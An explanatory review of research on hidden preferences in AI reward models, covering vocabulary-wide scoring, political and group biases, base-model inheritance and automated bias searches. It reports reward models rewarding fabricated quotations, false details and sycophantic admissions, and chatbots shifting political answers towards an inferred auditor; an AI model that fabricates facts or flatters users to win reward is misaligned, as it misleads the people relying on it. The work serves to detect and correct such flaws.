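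The lowest scores differed more between the two models. The Gemma-based model gave them to words for violence and cruelty, slurs and profanity, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues attribute the first pattern to training for harmlessness and the second to training for helpfulness. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

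Christian and colleagues then changed the question to ask for the worst thing ever. Negative words now scored higher, as they should, but the ranking did not fully reverse. Many tokens scored badly under both questions, and a few scored well under both, among them "depends", "impossible" and "sonder". A low score on the "greatest thing" question can therefore mean that the reward model treats the word as naming something bad, or as a poor answer to any question.

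The team also used word lists that experts had rated for emotional tone. For the "greatest" question, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may come from asking raters which answer is better, never which is worse, and they worry that it leaves reward models insensitive to differences among harmful answers. They did not test this explanation. For the "worst" question, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

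Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This would be a fault, since a word's frequency has no bearing on whether it names a great thing. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and after controlling for emotional tone, the counts became two, five and eight. The preference for common words is therefore well supported only for the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suspect it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words.

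### Comparison with people's choices

A ranking of words can look odd without being wrong, so Christian and colleagues turned to EloEverything for a human ranking to compare it with. This website shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and asks which they rank higher. It combines the choices into a single ranking with Elo, the system chess federations use to rate players. The data covered about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users over some 7,500 items.

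Many of the items run to several words, so the researchers replaced the one-word prompt with "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They scored the items on the site instead of the whole vocabulary. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the chance that two rankings put a random pair of items in the same order minus the chance that they put it in opposite orders. Tau between a reward model and the human ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, the average means that the model and the human ranking agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau between two reward models averaged 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

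The reward models therefore agree with one another more than with the website's users. Some of that agreement comes from shared base models and training data, so it doesn't show that the reward models found something the users missed. Their top choices also differed in strange ways. "Unconditional love" came first in five of the ten, but one model put "Sports bra" first and another put *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. The users ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the reward models ranked it well above the bottom.

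| Item | Rank among EloEverything users | Average rank across ten reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The gap for "Universe" is less dramatic than it looks, because averaging ten rankings that disagree pulls every item towards the middle, and almost nothing can have an average rank near 1. This also makes an average near the bottom more informative, since an item can average 6,591 out of about 7,500 only if most of the models ranked it near the bottom.

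The human rankings have their own faults. EloEverything's users are anonymous volunteers with no incentive to answer seriously, and they see pictures, which the reward models do not. Some items had very few votes. The rapper Mac Miller appeared in six pairings, compared with 3,195 for "Evolution". The site also asks "Which do you rank higher?", which invites a personal choice, while a reward model estimates what people in general would want from a chatbot. A user can sensibly rank sex above electronics, but most developers would not want a chatbot to call sex the greatest thing ever.

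### Names of groups

That defence is harder to make for the names of groups of people. Users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. In the whole-vocabulary search, the Llama-based GRM model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of its roughly 128,000 tokens.

Christian and colleagues think the preference data are the cause. Raters reject hateful answers, which often mention certain groups, so a reward model trained on those choices may learn to associate the groups' names with rejection. Earlier software for detecting hate speech made a similar mistake, flagging harmless sentences because they contained words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". The researchers did not trace the effect to particular training examples, and they complain that developers document their data too poorly for anyone to do so.

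In the Gemma-based GRM model, Christian and colleagues searched for the lowest-scoring short answers to the questions about the greatest thing and the worst thing, and "Jews" appeared in both lists. This looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all, which they call linguistic erasure, than like learned contempt. A model that had simply learned contempt should score "Jews" high as the worst thing. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid mentioning the group even when the user needs it to, for instance in a history lesson.

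The size of the problem is unclear, because any group's name is a strange answer to "the greatest thing ever". A better measure would compare the names of different groups under the same prompt. The result may also depend on the setting. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite when they tested race prefixes, with "I am black." usually scoring above "I am white." Their models had different training data, and the group's name described the speaker.

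### What the base model contributes

The results for the two GRM models hinted that some preferences come from the base model, not the preference data, but the results for all ten models were inconclusive. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly the models ranked tokens. However, the Gemma-based models also tended to rank higher on the RewardBench leaderboard, and when the researchers included both factors in one regression, leaderboard position explained most of the variation.

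Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the question using a wider set of prompts and their own training runs. They used psychologists' word list for two broad kinds of human concern: agency, which covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion, which covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the ranks of the two kinds of word.

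On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, as one would expect if the scores track a value and not a liking for certain words. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The difference is one of emphasis, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

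The results for a second word list, covering moral concerns, were less clear. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, so those differences may reflect familiarity with the words rather than a moral leaning.

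Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the base models. The probabilities that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 assigned to 82 of the nouns showed it, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the raw versions, which had only learned to predict text. The researchers also turned the difference between two language models into a reward score. The idea comes from the theory of the second training stage. If a developer trains a language model against a reward r with a penalty for drift, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with r. Run backwards, this means that any two language models define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

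r(y) = log q(y) − log p(y), up to a constant and a scale

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the first and second model give to answer y. The raw formula has a practical flaw. A token with a probability of one in a billion under p and one in a million under q gets a score of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

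score(y) = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.63. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure recovered all ten.

The method gave "Freedom" the highest score of all the shared tokens when applied to the change from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. "Love" had the second lowest score, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" outscored "Love" every time. With few exceptions, the gap grew with model size, so using a larger base model does not avoid this difference.

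The training runs provide the strongest evidence. The team took the instruction-tuned versions of the same two small models and trained each into a reward model, using the same settings and preference pairs for both. Some runs used Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and others used sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs drawn from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The team saved a copy of each network after every thousand training steps and scored the vocabulary again.

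With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then held steady for the remaining two thirds of training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words, but the gap did not close. Across all the runs, more data narrowed the gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference.

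Reward models do inherit values from their base models, but how much survives depends on the amount of training. In additional runs, a model built from Qwen2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two had not closed after 106,000 pairs. The GRM models still show a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. All of these runs used far fewer than the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, so it is unclear whether its Qwen-based and Llama-based versions still differ in this way. Inspecting only the preference data would miss this source of hidden preferences, because the same pairs produced different values in reward models built from different base models.

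### Opinion surveys

A survey question has a short, complete list of answers, so an inspector can score them all and compare the scores with how people responded. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this for seven reward models, including OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model. Its main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. OpinionQA includes the answers of 60 groups, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party.

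The first step converts scores into shares, as though the reward model were a population of respondents:

share of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the options

Suppose a question's four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", score 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The shares come to about 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%. Suppose a group of respondents split 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The second step measures how much share would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Here the total is 0.39. Dividing by the longest possible move, 3 places, gives 0.13, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment of 0.87. Elle averaged this figure over all the questions for each group and each reward model.

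The level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, a second dataset in which people from many countries rated conversations with chatbots, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. The seven models ranked the OpinionQA groups more consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and party (0.83), and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and worse with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

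Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some groups, but the first step of the method allows another explanation. The shares depend on the scale of each reward model's scores. A reward model whose scores barely vary will give every option nearly the same share, so it will appear to agree best with whichever group has the most divided opinions, and poorly with a group whose members mostly give the same extreme answer. If several of the seven models have narrow score ranges, they would order the groups similarly without sharing any opinion. Checking which option each reward model scores highest would avoid the problem, because it needs only the order of the scores.

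Elle did use the highest-scoring option in a second set of tests, on stereotypes. A typical item in the BBQ dataset describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Some versions include the information needed to answer, and in the others the correct answer is "unknown". The Beaver model never chose "unknown", while OpenAssistant's 1-billion-parameter model strongly favoured it. In StereoSet, another dataset, the options are a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. Two models, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, usually scored the stereotype highest. Three others picked the unrelated sentence about as often as the other two options, which suggests that they failed to interpret the question, so their lack of a preference for stereotypes is not evidence that they are unbiased.

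The third test measured whether instructions could change a reward model's opinions. For each of 180 groups, Elle put a description in front of each question, for example telling the model to answer as a woman would. The prompts had small effects, and most models matched a group's real answers better without them, so a developer could not fix these seven models by writing a better prompt. The result may not hold for models such as NVIDIA's Ultra GenRM, which is designed to follow written principles.

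Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, from models that are now old, and used one multiple-choice format for the main results. Fein and colleagues later found that reward models favour options in certain positions, so the format may affect the results more than the paper's single check suggests.

### Left and right

Surveys cover many topics, so averaging their results can hide a political slant. Fulay, Kabbara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested for one directly by scoring left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same issues. One left-leaning statement was "The government should heavily subsidize health care", and its counterpart was that private markets are the best way to keep care affordable (MIT News, *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias*). A language model wrote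 the statements, and the researchers checked a sample by hand and ran a program that detects political stance.

Several released reward models trained on human preferences scored the left-leaning statements higher. The researchers had half expected this, because the people who label preference data have political views. They then trained reward models only on facts, reasoning that a model that had only learned to score true statements such as "The British museum is located in London" above false ones should have no political leaning. These models also leaned left, with all four factual datasets. The lean seemed to grow with model size. It was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

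The example statements on family leave differ in more than their politics. The left-leaning one says that the law should require leave "to support working parents", while the right-leaning one says that leave should be voluntary and up to employers, without giving a reason. A reward model might favour the kind-sounding reason whatever the policy. An inspector could check by adding a reason to the right-leaning statement. The variation by topic suggests that this is not the full explanation, unless the statements on taxes and the death penalty happened to be worded differently.

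Kabbara told MIT News that the researchers were surprised to see the lean persist after training on supposedly objective data, and that the field still needs to understand why. The factual datasets could contain a slight political slant. The base model could also have learned to associate factual-sounding text with left-leaning text, so training it to reward one would reward the other. The second explanation fits the agency and communion results, which also involve a trait that the preference data did not supply.

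*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) measured three families of openly available chatbot models and found that the base versions were close to neutral, while the versions tuned to follow instructions had moved left. Size made little difference in these models. If base models start out neutral, it is harder to argue that reward models trained only on facts inherited their lean from them. A base model's neutral answers may still hide associations that later training brings out, but neither group of researchers tested that.

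Chatbots' survey answers can also change depending on who seems to be asking, a problem that reward models partly avoid. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave three political questionnaires to six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default. On the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test, their averages ran from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Their answers moved to the right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left moved the most. Part of the measured lean may therefore reflect a guess about who is asking. Fulay and colleagues scored statements on their own, with no user in the prompt. Adding a user's opinion to the prompt would probably bring the problem back, because reward models also favour agreement with the user.

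### Answers longer than a word

Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. At an assumed rate of 1,000 answers a second, scoring every token in the 128,000-token vocabulary of a Llama-based reward model takes about two minutes. Scoring all two-token answers would take about six months, and all three-token answers about 66,000 years.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers invented to find strings that defeat a chatbot's safety training. The method starts with a placeholder text, uses the network's internal calculations to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries them and repeats. In the Gemma-based GRM model, the best single token had scored 4.6. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4 and a longer one, a garbled message about love and imperfection, that scored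 9.7. Responses that called the question subjective also scored well, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. The search returns one high-scoring text from each starting point and doesn't rank the alternatives, so it can miss preferences that the complete search would have caught.

Many of these texts were ungrammatical, and a chatbot would be unlikely to write them, especially if its training penalised drifting from the starting model. Single words are also unusual inputs for a reward model, because preference data consists largely of full replies, so a high score for "freedom" doesn't establish that the model would favour an essay praising deregulation. Scoring single words can't detect preferences about how an answer weighs two sides or which product it recommends first.

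Another limit is that scoring every answer to one prompt doesn't show how the model would score answers to untested prompts. The 54 prompts in the later study all ask for the best or worst thing in slightly different words. An inspector could score a full list of company names in the same way, but would learn only how they rank under the questions tried.

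## Automated searches for preferences nobody had listed

Scoring every possible answer works only when the answers are very short, and a paired test works only for a feature somebody has already thought of. Since 2024, researchers have tried to overcome both limits by using software to suggest features. Some searches use a language model to propose what may have raised the scores of a set of answers. Others look for patterns inside the reward model's network or in the preference data used to train it.

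### Guessing, testing and refining

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that runs as a loop. A language model proposes features in plain words, the reward model's scores test them, and a language model then writes variations on the best ones. Two measurements decide whether a feature A counts as a bias:

R(A) = average of (score of the answer with A − score of the answer without A)

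J(A) = share of those pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with A

R(A) is the result of an ordinary paired test. J(A) comes from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human readers. Wang and colleagues call A a bias when R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 50%, meaning that the reward model scores an answer higher for a change that the judge rates as making it worse. Without the judge, the search would mostly find that the reward model gives good answers high scores.

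Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, such as workplace emails and requests for help with unethical behaviour, and had language models write user questions for each. Six open chatbots, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model was then shown several answers to one question, sorted by score, and named features that were more common at one end of the ranking. Wang and colleagues didn't mention reward models to it, because they wanted fresh guesses rather than a list of known faults. They also reversed the scores so that the highest-scoring answers appeared to be the worst, which pushed the language model to look for faults in them.

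The search started with 64 proposals per topic. For each proposal, GPT-5 mini rewrote a sample of answers to add the feature, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model and the judge compared the versions. The search kept the candidates with the best combination of high R and low J, asked for four variations on each, and repeated the process. After five rounds it had tried 320 candidates per topic.

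Wang and colleagues tested the surviving features on new prompts with three rewriting models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in case one rewriter habitually changed something else along with the feature. This precaution was necessary, because adding long, wordy bullet points to lists of TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 points with one rewriter but only by 0.27 and 0.99 with the others. The researchers then removed duplicates and features they didn't consider undesirable, and tested the rest on a final set of unused prompts.

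The search only requires submitting answers and reading scores, so it could run on a reward model whose weights are private. Most of the cost is fees for Claude's judgments, which is why Wang and colleagues tested only Skywork's V2 family.

### What the search found in a Skywork model

The main target was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was built on Llama 3.1 and led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search produced 17 candidate preferences from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten held up on the final prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The table lists five of these, with the range across the three rewriters.

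| Topic of the prompts | Feature added to the answer | Change in score | Judge prefers the altered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on politics | Three spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Plausible but invented events | An uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Advice to see a mental-health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
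| Help with unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21% to 57% |
| The chatbot's own consciousness | A claim to learn continuously from conversations | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |

The preference for triple spaces surprised Wang and colleagues most. One of the sampled answers contained a typing error, so the language model proposed the feature "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalised that feature and the next variation, repeated words. The third variation, extra spacing, raised the score, and the fourth was triple spaces. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the search could have reached them only through variations.

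Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces clearly raised the score on 11 topics, by up to 2.37 points for people seeking confirmation of a conspiracy theory, and clearly lowered it on seven, by up to 3.68 points for workplace emails. The average effect across the 20 topics was about +0.07 points, so a search that pooled them would have found almost nothing, even though the effect was large on most individual topics. Similarly, adding a list raised the score by only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide.

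The invented quotations led to a more serious finding. In one example, a user asks whether a video game's latest update secretly let owners of different machines play together. In the original answer, the chatbot says it can't verify this, and the altered answer adds a made-up denial from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the search had found a narrow case of a broader preference, so they wrote a new feature by hand, "specific hallucinated details and subtly false information" about the invented event. It raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives the false answer about a 93% chance of being preferred. The judge preferred the false answer only 16% of the time.

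Seven of the 17 candidates failed the final test, although all had already passed statistical checks on separate prompts and a manual review. Four of the seven did not reliably raise the reward model's score. The other three, including ending an answer with "Hope this helps!", did raise it reliably, but the judge didn't clearly object to them. This failure rate of about 40% is a reason to keep the final test.

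Some of the ten confirmed finds have another possible explanation. Many of the original answers on sensitive topics were bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Almost any added sentence might raise the score of such a short answer, so the reward model may be penalising curtness rather than favouring advice about therapists in particular. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to keep the length roughly the same, but adding a sentence to a five-word answer makes it much longer. Whether the advice is a fault is also a matter of opinion, in this case Claude's.

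Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated refinement helped by comparing three versions of the search, each with 320 candidate biases per topic. One ran five rounds with four variations per survivor, another ran three rounds with eight, and the third proposed all 320 at once and kept the best. They call the third version best-of-N, though it selects among biases, not answers. The five-round version did best and the single-round version did worst. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any survivors, so the ordering is suggestive at most.

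### Testing the search on known biases

A search that reports ten biases may have missed a hundred. To estimate how much theirs missed, Wang and colleagues injected biases of their own into the scores of an ordinary reward model. They used three features that a simple text pattern can detect:

- an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly"
- section headings
- bulleted or numbered lists

They added a fixed bonus to an answer's score whenever it had the feature. A second copy of the reward model, with the same amount subtracted instead, served as the judge. They added random noise to both copies' scores to imitate other influences on a score, then checked whether the language model named the feature among its first guesses.

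Wang and colleagues report no overall recovery rate. They plot success against two conditions, the share of sampled answers that already contained the feature and the strength of the bonus, with ten attempts at each point. Eight successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%, so only the broad shapes of the curves are informative. The share of answers with the feature mattered a great deal. The language model usually named a feature that some answers had and others lacked, but often missed one that nearly all or nearly none had. The strength of the bonus mattered less than expected. For the "Sure" openings, the language model proposed the right feature even when noise almost hid the bonus.

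Wang and colleagues infer from this that the language model proposes some features just because they appear in the answers, such as opening with "Sure", whether or not the scores support them. This is harmless in the full search, where later tests remove bad proposals, but it makes the recall test easier than it looks. All three injected features are familiar chatbot habits that a language model could propose without seeing any scores. The test also covered only the first step, so it doesn't show how often the complete loop would have confirmed an injected bias. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. Their evidence supports that for matters of format, but not for features a language model wouldn't propose.

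### Explaining one ranking at a time

The loop has to start again for every new reward model and topic. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead trained a language model to explain rankings directly. Given a prompt, two answers and which answer the reward model scored higher, it names features that might account for the gap. During training, GPT-5.4 mini added each proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If these edits raised the lower score and reduced the higher one, the explanation counted as good, and the explainer learned to prefer such explanations to failed ones.

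The two-way check directly measures false alarms. He and colleagues tested three reward models on 300 new pairs each, with three explanations per pair. Between 38% and 48% of explanations from the trained explainer passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without training and 19% to 23% for an older method that chose from a fixed list. More than half of the best explainer's suggestions failed at least one check. A failure on one pair doesn't prove that the reward model ignores the feature everywhere, but an inspector who relied on untested explanations would be misled about half the time.

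He and colleagues then looked for general biases. They took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a released reward model with 7 billion parameters, generated explanations, dropped those that failed the checks, and had GPT-5.5 group the rest and pick out the ones unrelated to quality. Six suspects remained:

- padding
- more formal wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- mentioning adjacent topics
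- more decisive wording
- precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

The differences can be tiny, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" in place of "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

Most of the six closely resemble preferences researchers had already listed, for length, flattery and confidence. The preference for stated uncertainty is less familiar. Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure", whereas RM-Mistral-7B seems to give higher scores to answers that quantify their uncertainty. The two results are compatible, since an invented confidence range sounds more expert than an admission of doubt.

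The evidence that the six features matter comes from retraining. He and colleagues added the suspect features to worse answers and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data reached 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for about 2.5 points of the gain. For a small Skywork model, they added 0.4 points over ordinary data. The search requires only the reward model's scores and the computing time to train an explainer, but the retraining requires the model's weights.

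Lai, Ou and colleagues (*BiasScope*, 2026) ran a similar search on language-model graders, which can also explain their choices in words. Starting from seven known biases, they rewrote the worse answer in each pair to show one of them, collected the cases where the grader wrongly preferred it, and asked the grader to elaborate on its mistaken reasoning. A larger model then named new biases from these explanations. They reported between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven open models, including a preference for novelty and for answers that copy the source text exactly.

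Those counts use a lenient standard, because a bias qualified if it raised the grader's error rate at all on a benchmark with known answers, with no test of whether the rise could be chance. The 48 biases were found in the smallest grader, which already got 48.6% of the pairs wrong, close to guessing. The validated biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, so many of them are probably real, but the number per model is not very informative.

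Searches can also look for failures without naming them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to guide a search for answers it scores wrongly, then retrains the model on them. Wang and colleagues point out that such examples are hard to turn into a description of a general bias, which is what an outside inspector needs.

### Looking inside the network

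An inspector with the weights can skip the guessing from outside and look for the concepts the network uses. At each layer, the network represents a text as a long list of numbers h, and any single number usually mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training forces most f values to zero for any given text, which tends to give each feature one recognisable meaning, such as "a web address" or "an apology". To measure a feature's effect on the score, the inspector subtracts its term from h, runs the rest of the network, and records the change.

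Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for unlisted preferences in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's public preference data. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 features at each of six layers. Removing every feature in turn would have been slow, so they used a quick approximation to pick the 300 that seemed to matter most and removed only those, which cut the work about a hundredfold.

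Some of the features were plainly undesirable. The reward model penalised "I don't know" so heavily that, where this was the right reply, an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France scored higher. It penalised web addresses and repeated text, and rewarded "Thank you. No problem!" added to an answer. Although the autoencoder was not set up to look for sycophancy, it also revealed a large bonus for a chatbot that told the user "You're right" and admitted to being wrong, even when its original answer was correct.

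The method has clear limits, which Riggs acknowledged. In most of these cases, removing the features closed only part of the gap in score, even when the next most relevant features were also removed. Riggs never found a working explanation for some features, such as those that responded to film titles and famous names. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in score, out of about 155,000. A reader asked whether the method worked better than reading high-scoring answers and testing hunches. Riggs replied that features help isolate an effect, but he gave no comparison. He also thought the reward model was poor and expected better models to have fewer such quirks. Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts to find undesirable features with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful than their search with a language model.

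Later work uses sparse autoencoders in other ways. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that developers can change a preference by editing the weights in the final scoring step. This does not help with models already released without that design. *SAFER* (2025) uses preference data about safety to rank features by how much more active they are in chosen answers than in rejected ones. These features are then used to identify the training examples that matter most, and altering a few of those examples can either improve or damage a reward model's safety without affecting ordinary conversation. The method is therefore also useful to someone who wants to slant a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses autoencoders to look for the brittle features responsible when rankings flip after a paraphrase, an inserted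 pattern or a backdoor trigger.

### Searching the preference data

A reward model learns many of its preferences from the preference pairs it is trained on, so an inspector can also search those pairs without using the reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven public datasets, including votes from the LMArena site and the mixture used for the Allen Institute's Tulu 3. They converted the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had only 32 features, of which four were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 read five strong examples of each feature and described it in a phrase. A smaller model checked each description against 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept only the descriptions that predicted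 the feature reliably.

The last step estimates how each feature z affects the chance that people pick an answer, with the difference in word count held constant:

P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·difference in length)

Here α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the data, and β captures the effect of the feature. The largest effect Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was that refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many of the pairs where a refusal lost, the refusal was correct and the winning answer was toxic. The people who labelled Anthropic's data preferred refusals. Users of LMArena and Reddit also liked flippant jokes, which Anthropic's labellers disliked. Developers often combine such datasets, and a reward model trained on the combination could learn either preference or a mix of the two.

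Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and its other abilities changed little. This is good evidence that the votes caused the reward model's preference. The finding is relevant to released models because NVIDIA trained its Qwen3-based GenRM partly on LMArena votes, although NVIDIA's synthetic safety examples may offset their effect.

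Other features are harder to interpret. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture differences in values, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, yet 75% of the people who labelled it described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. The correlation is real, but it would be wrong to infer that people dislike sustainability. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

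Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful and all 47 as understandable. The features matched people's written reasons for their choices 60% of the time, versus 33% for randomly chosen features. But they captured only about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method, prompts a language model to write principles that would explain the labels. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it found fewer significant preferences and missed the votes against refusals.

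Searching the data takes fairly little compute, since checking all 32 descriptions requires at most 9,600 short judgments per dataset. But the search needs the preference pairs, which many developers don't publish, and it can't find a preference that came from the base model, such as the leaning towards freedom or love that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma.

### What the searches find and miss

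These searches work best on habits of style and phrasing that turn up in ordinary answers. Padding, spacing, bold type, flattery and invented quotations are common enough to appear in a sample and small enough for a rewriter to add. Wang and colleagues told their language model to avoid features that would need major changes to an answer, so their search would have difficulty proposing a feature such as leaving out one side of an argument without saying so.

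Searches that use a judge also miss any preference the judge shares. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the chatbots that leaned left by default on political questionnaires. If a reward model favoured left-leaning answers, Claude might prefer them too, and the search would then count the feature as an improvement and discard it. The same would happen with any opinion or brand that both models favoured. Using a judge from a different developer, or a panel of people with varied views, would reduce the problem at some cost.

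None of the 17 candidates from Skywork's model or the six from RM-Mistral-7B is a preference for a company or a product. This is only weak evidence that the models have no commercial preferences, because none of Wang and colleagues' 20 topics is a request for a product recommendation. A preference for one brand therefore had little chance to affect the scores.

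## Whether a reward model's preferences reach the trained model

A reward model's preference for triple spaces or invented quotations affects users only if training passes it on to the chatbot they use. The tests by Fein and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because they all score finished answers and none trains a chatbot on the five reward models. On training, they write only that a preference for familiar phrasing "can push" a chatbot towards that phrasing. Other researchers have run such training, and OpenAI has published two accounts of reward signals that changed ChatGPT in ways the company did not intend.

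### What decides how much passes on

The theory that Christian and colleagues ran backwards also predicts how much a chatbot should change when a developer trains it on a reward r with a drift penalty of weight β:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

A gap of d points between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(d/β). Suppose a chatbot uses bold type in 1% of its answers, and the reward model gives answers with bold type 0.05 points more than otherwise equal answers. If β is 0.01, the value NVIDIA used in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the odds of bold type grow 148-fold, and it should end up in 60% of answers. If β is 0.1, it should end up in 1.6%.

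As *Reward Bias Substitution* points out, doubling every score in the formula has the same effect as halving β but leaves every ranking unchanged. Two reward models can therefore have identical win rates on every paired test and still train different chatbots.

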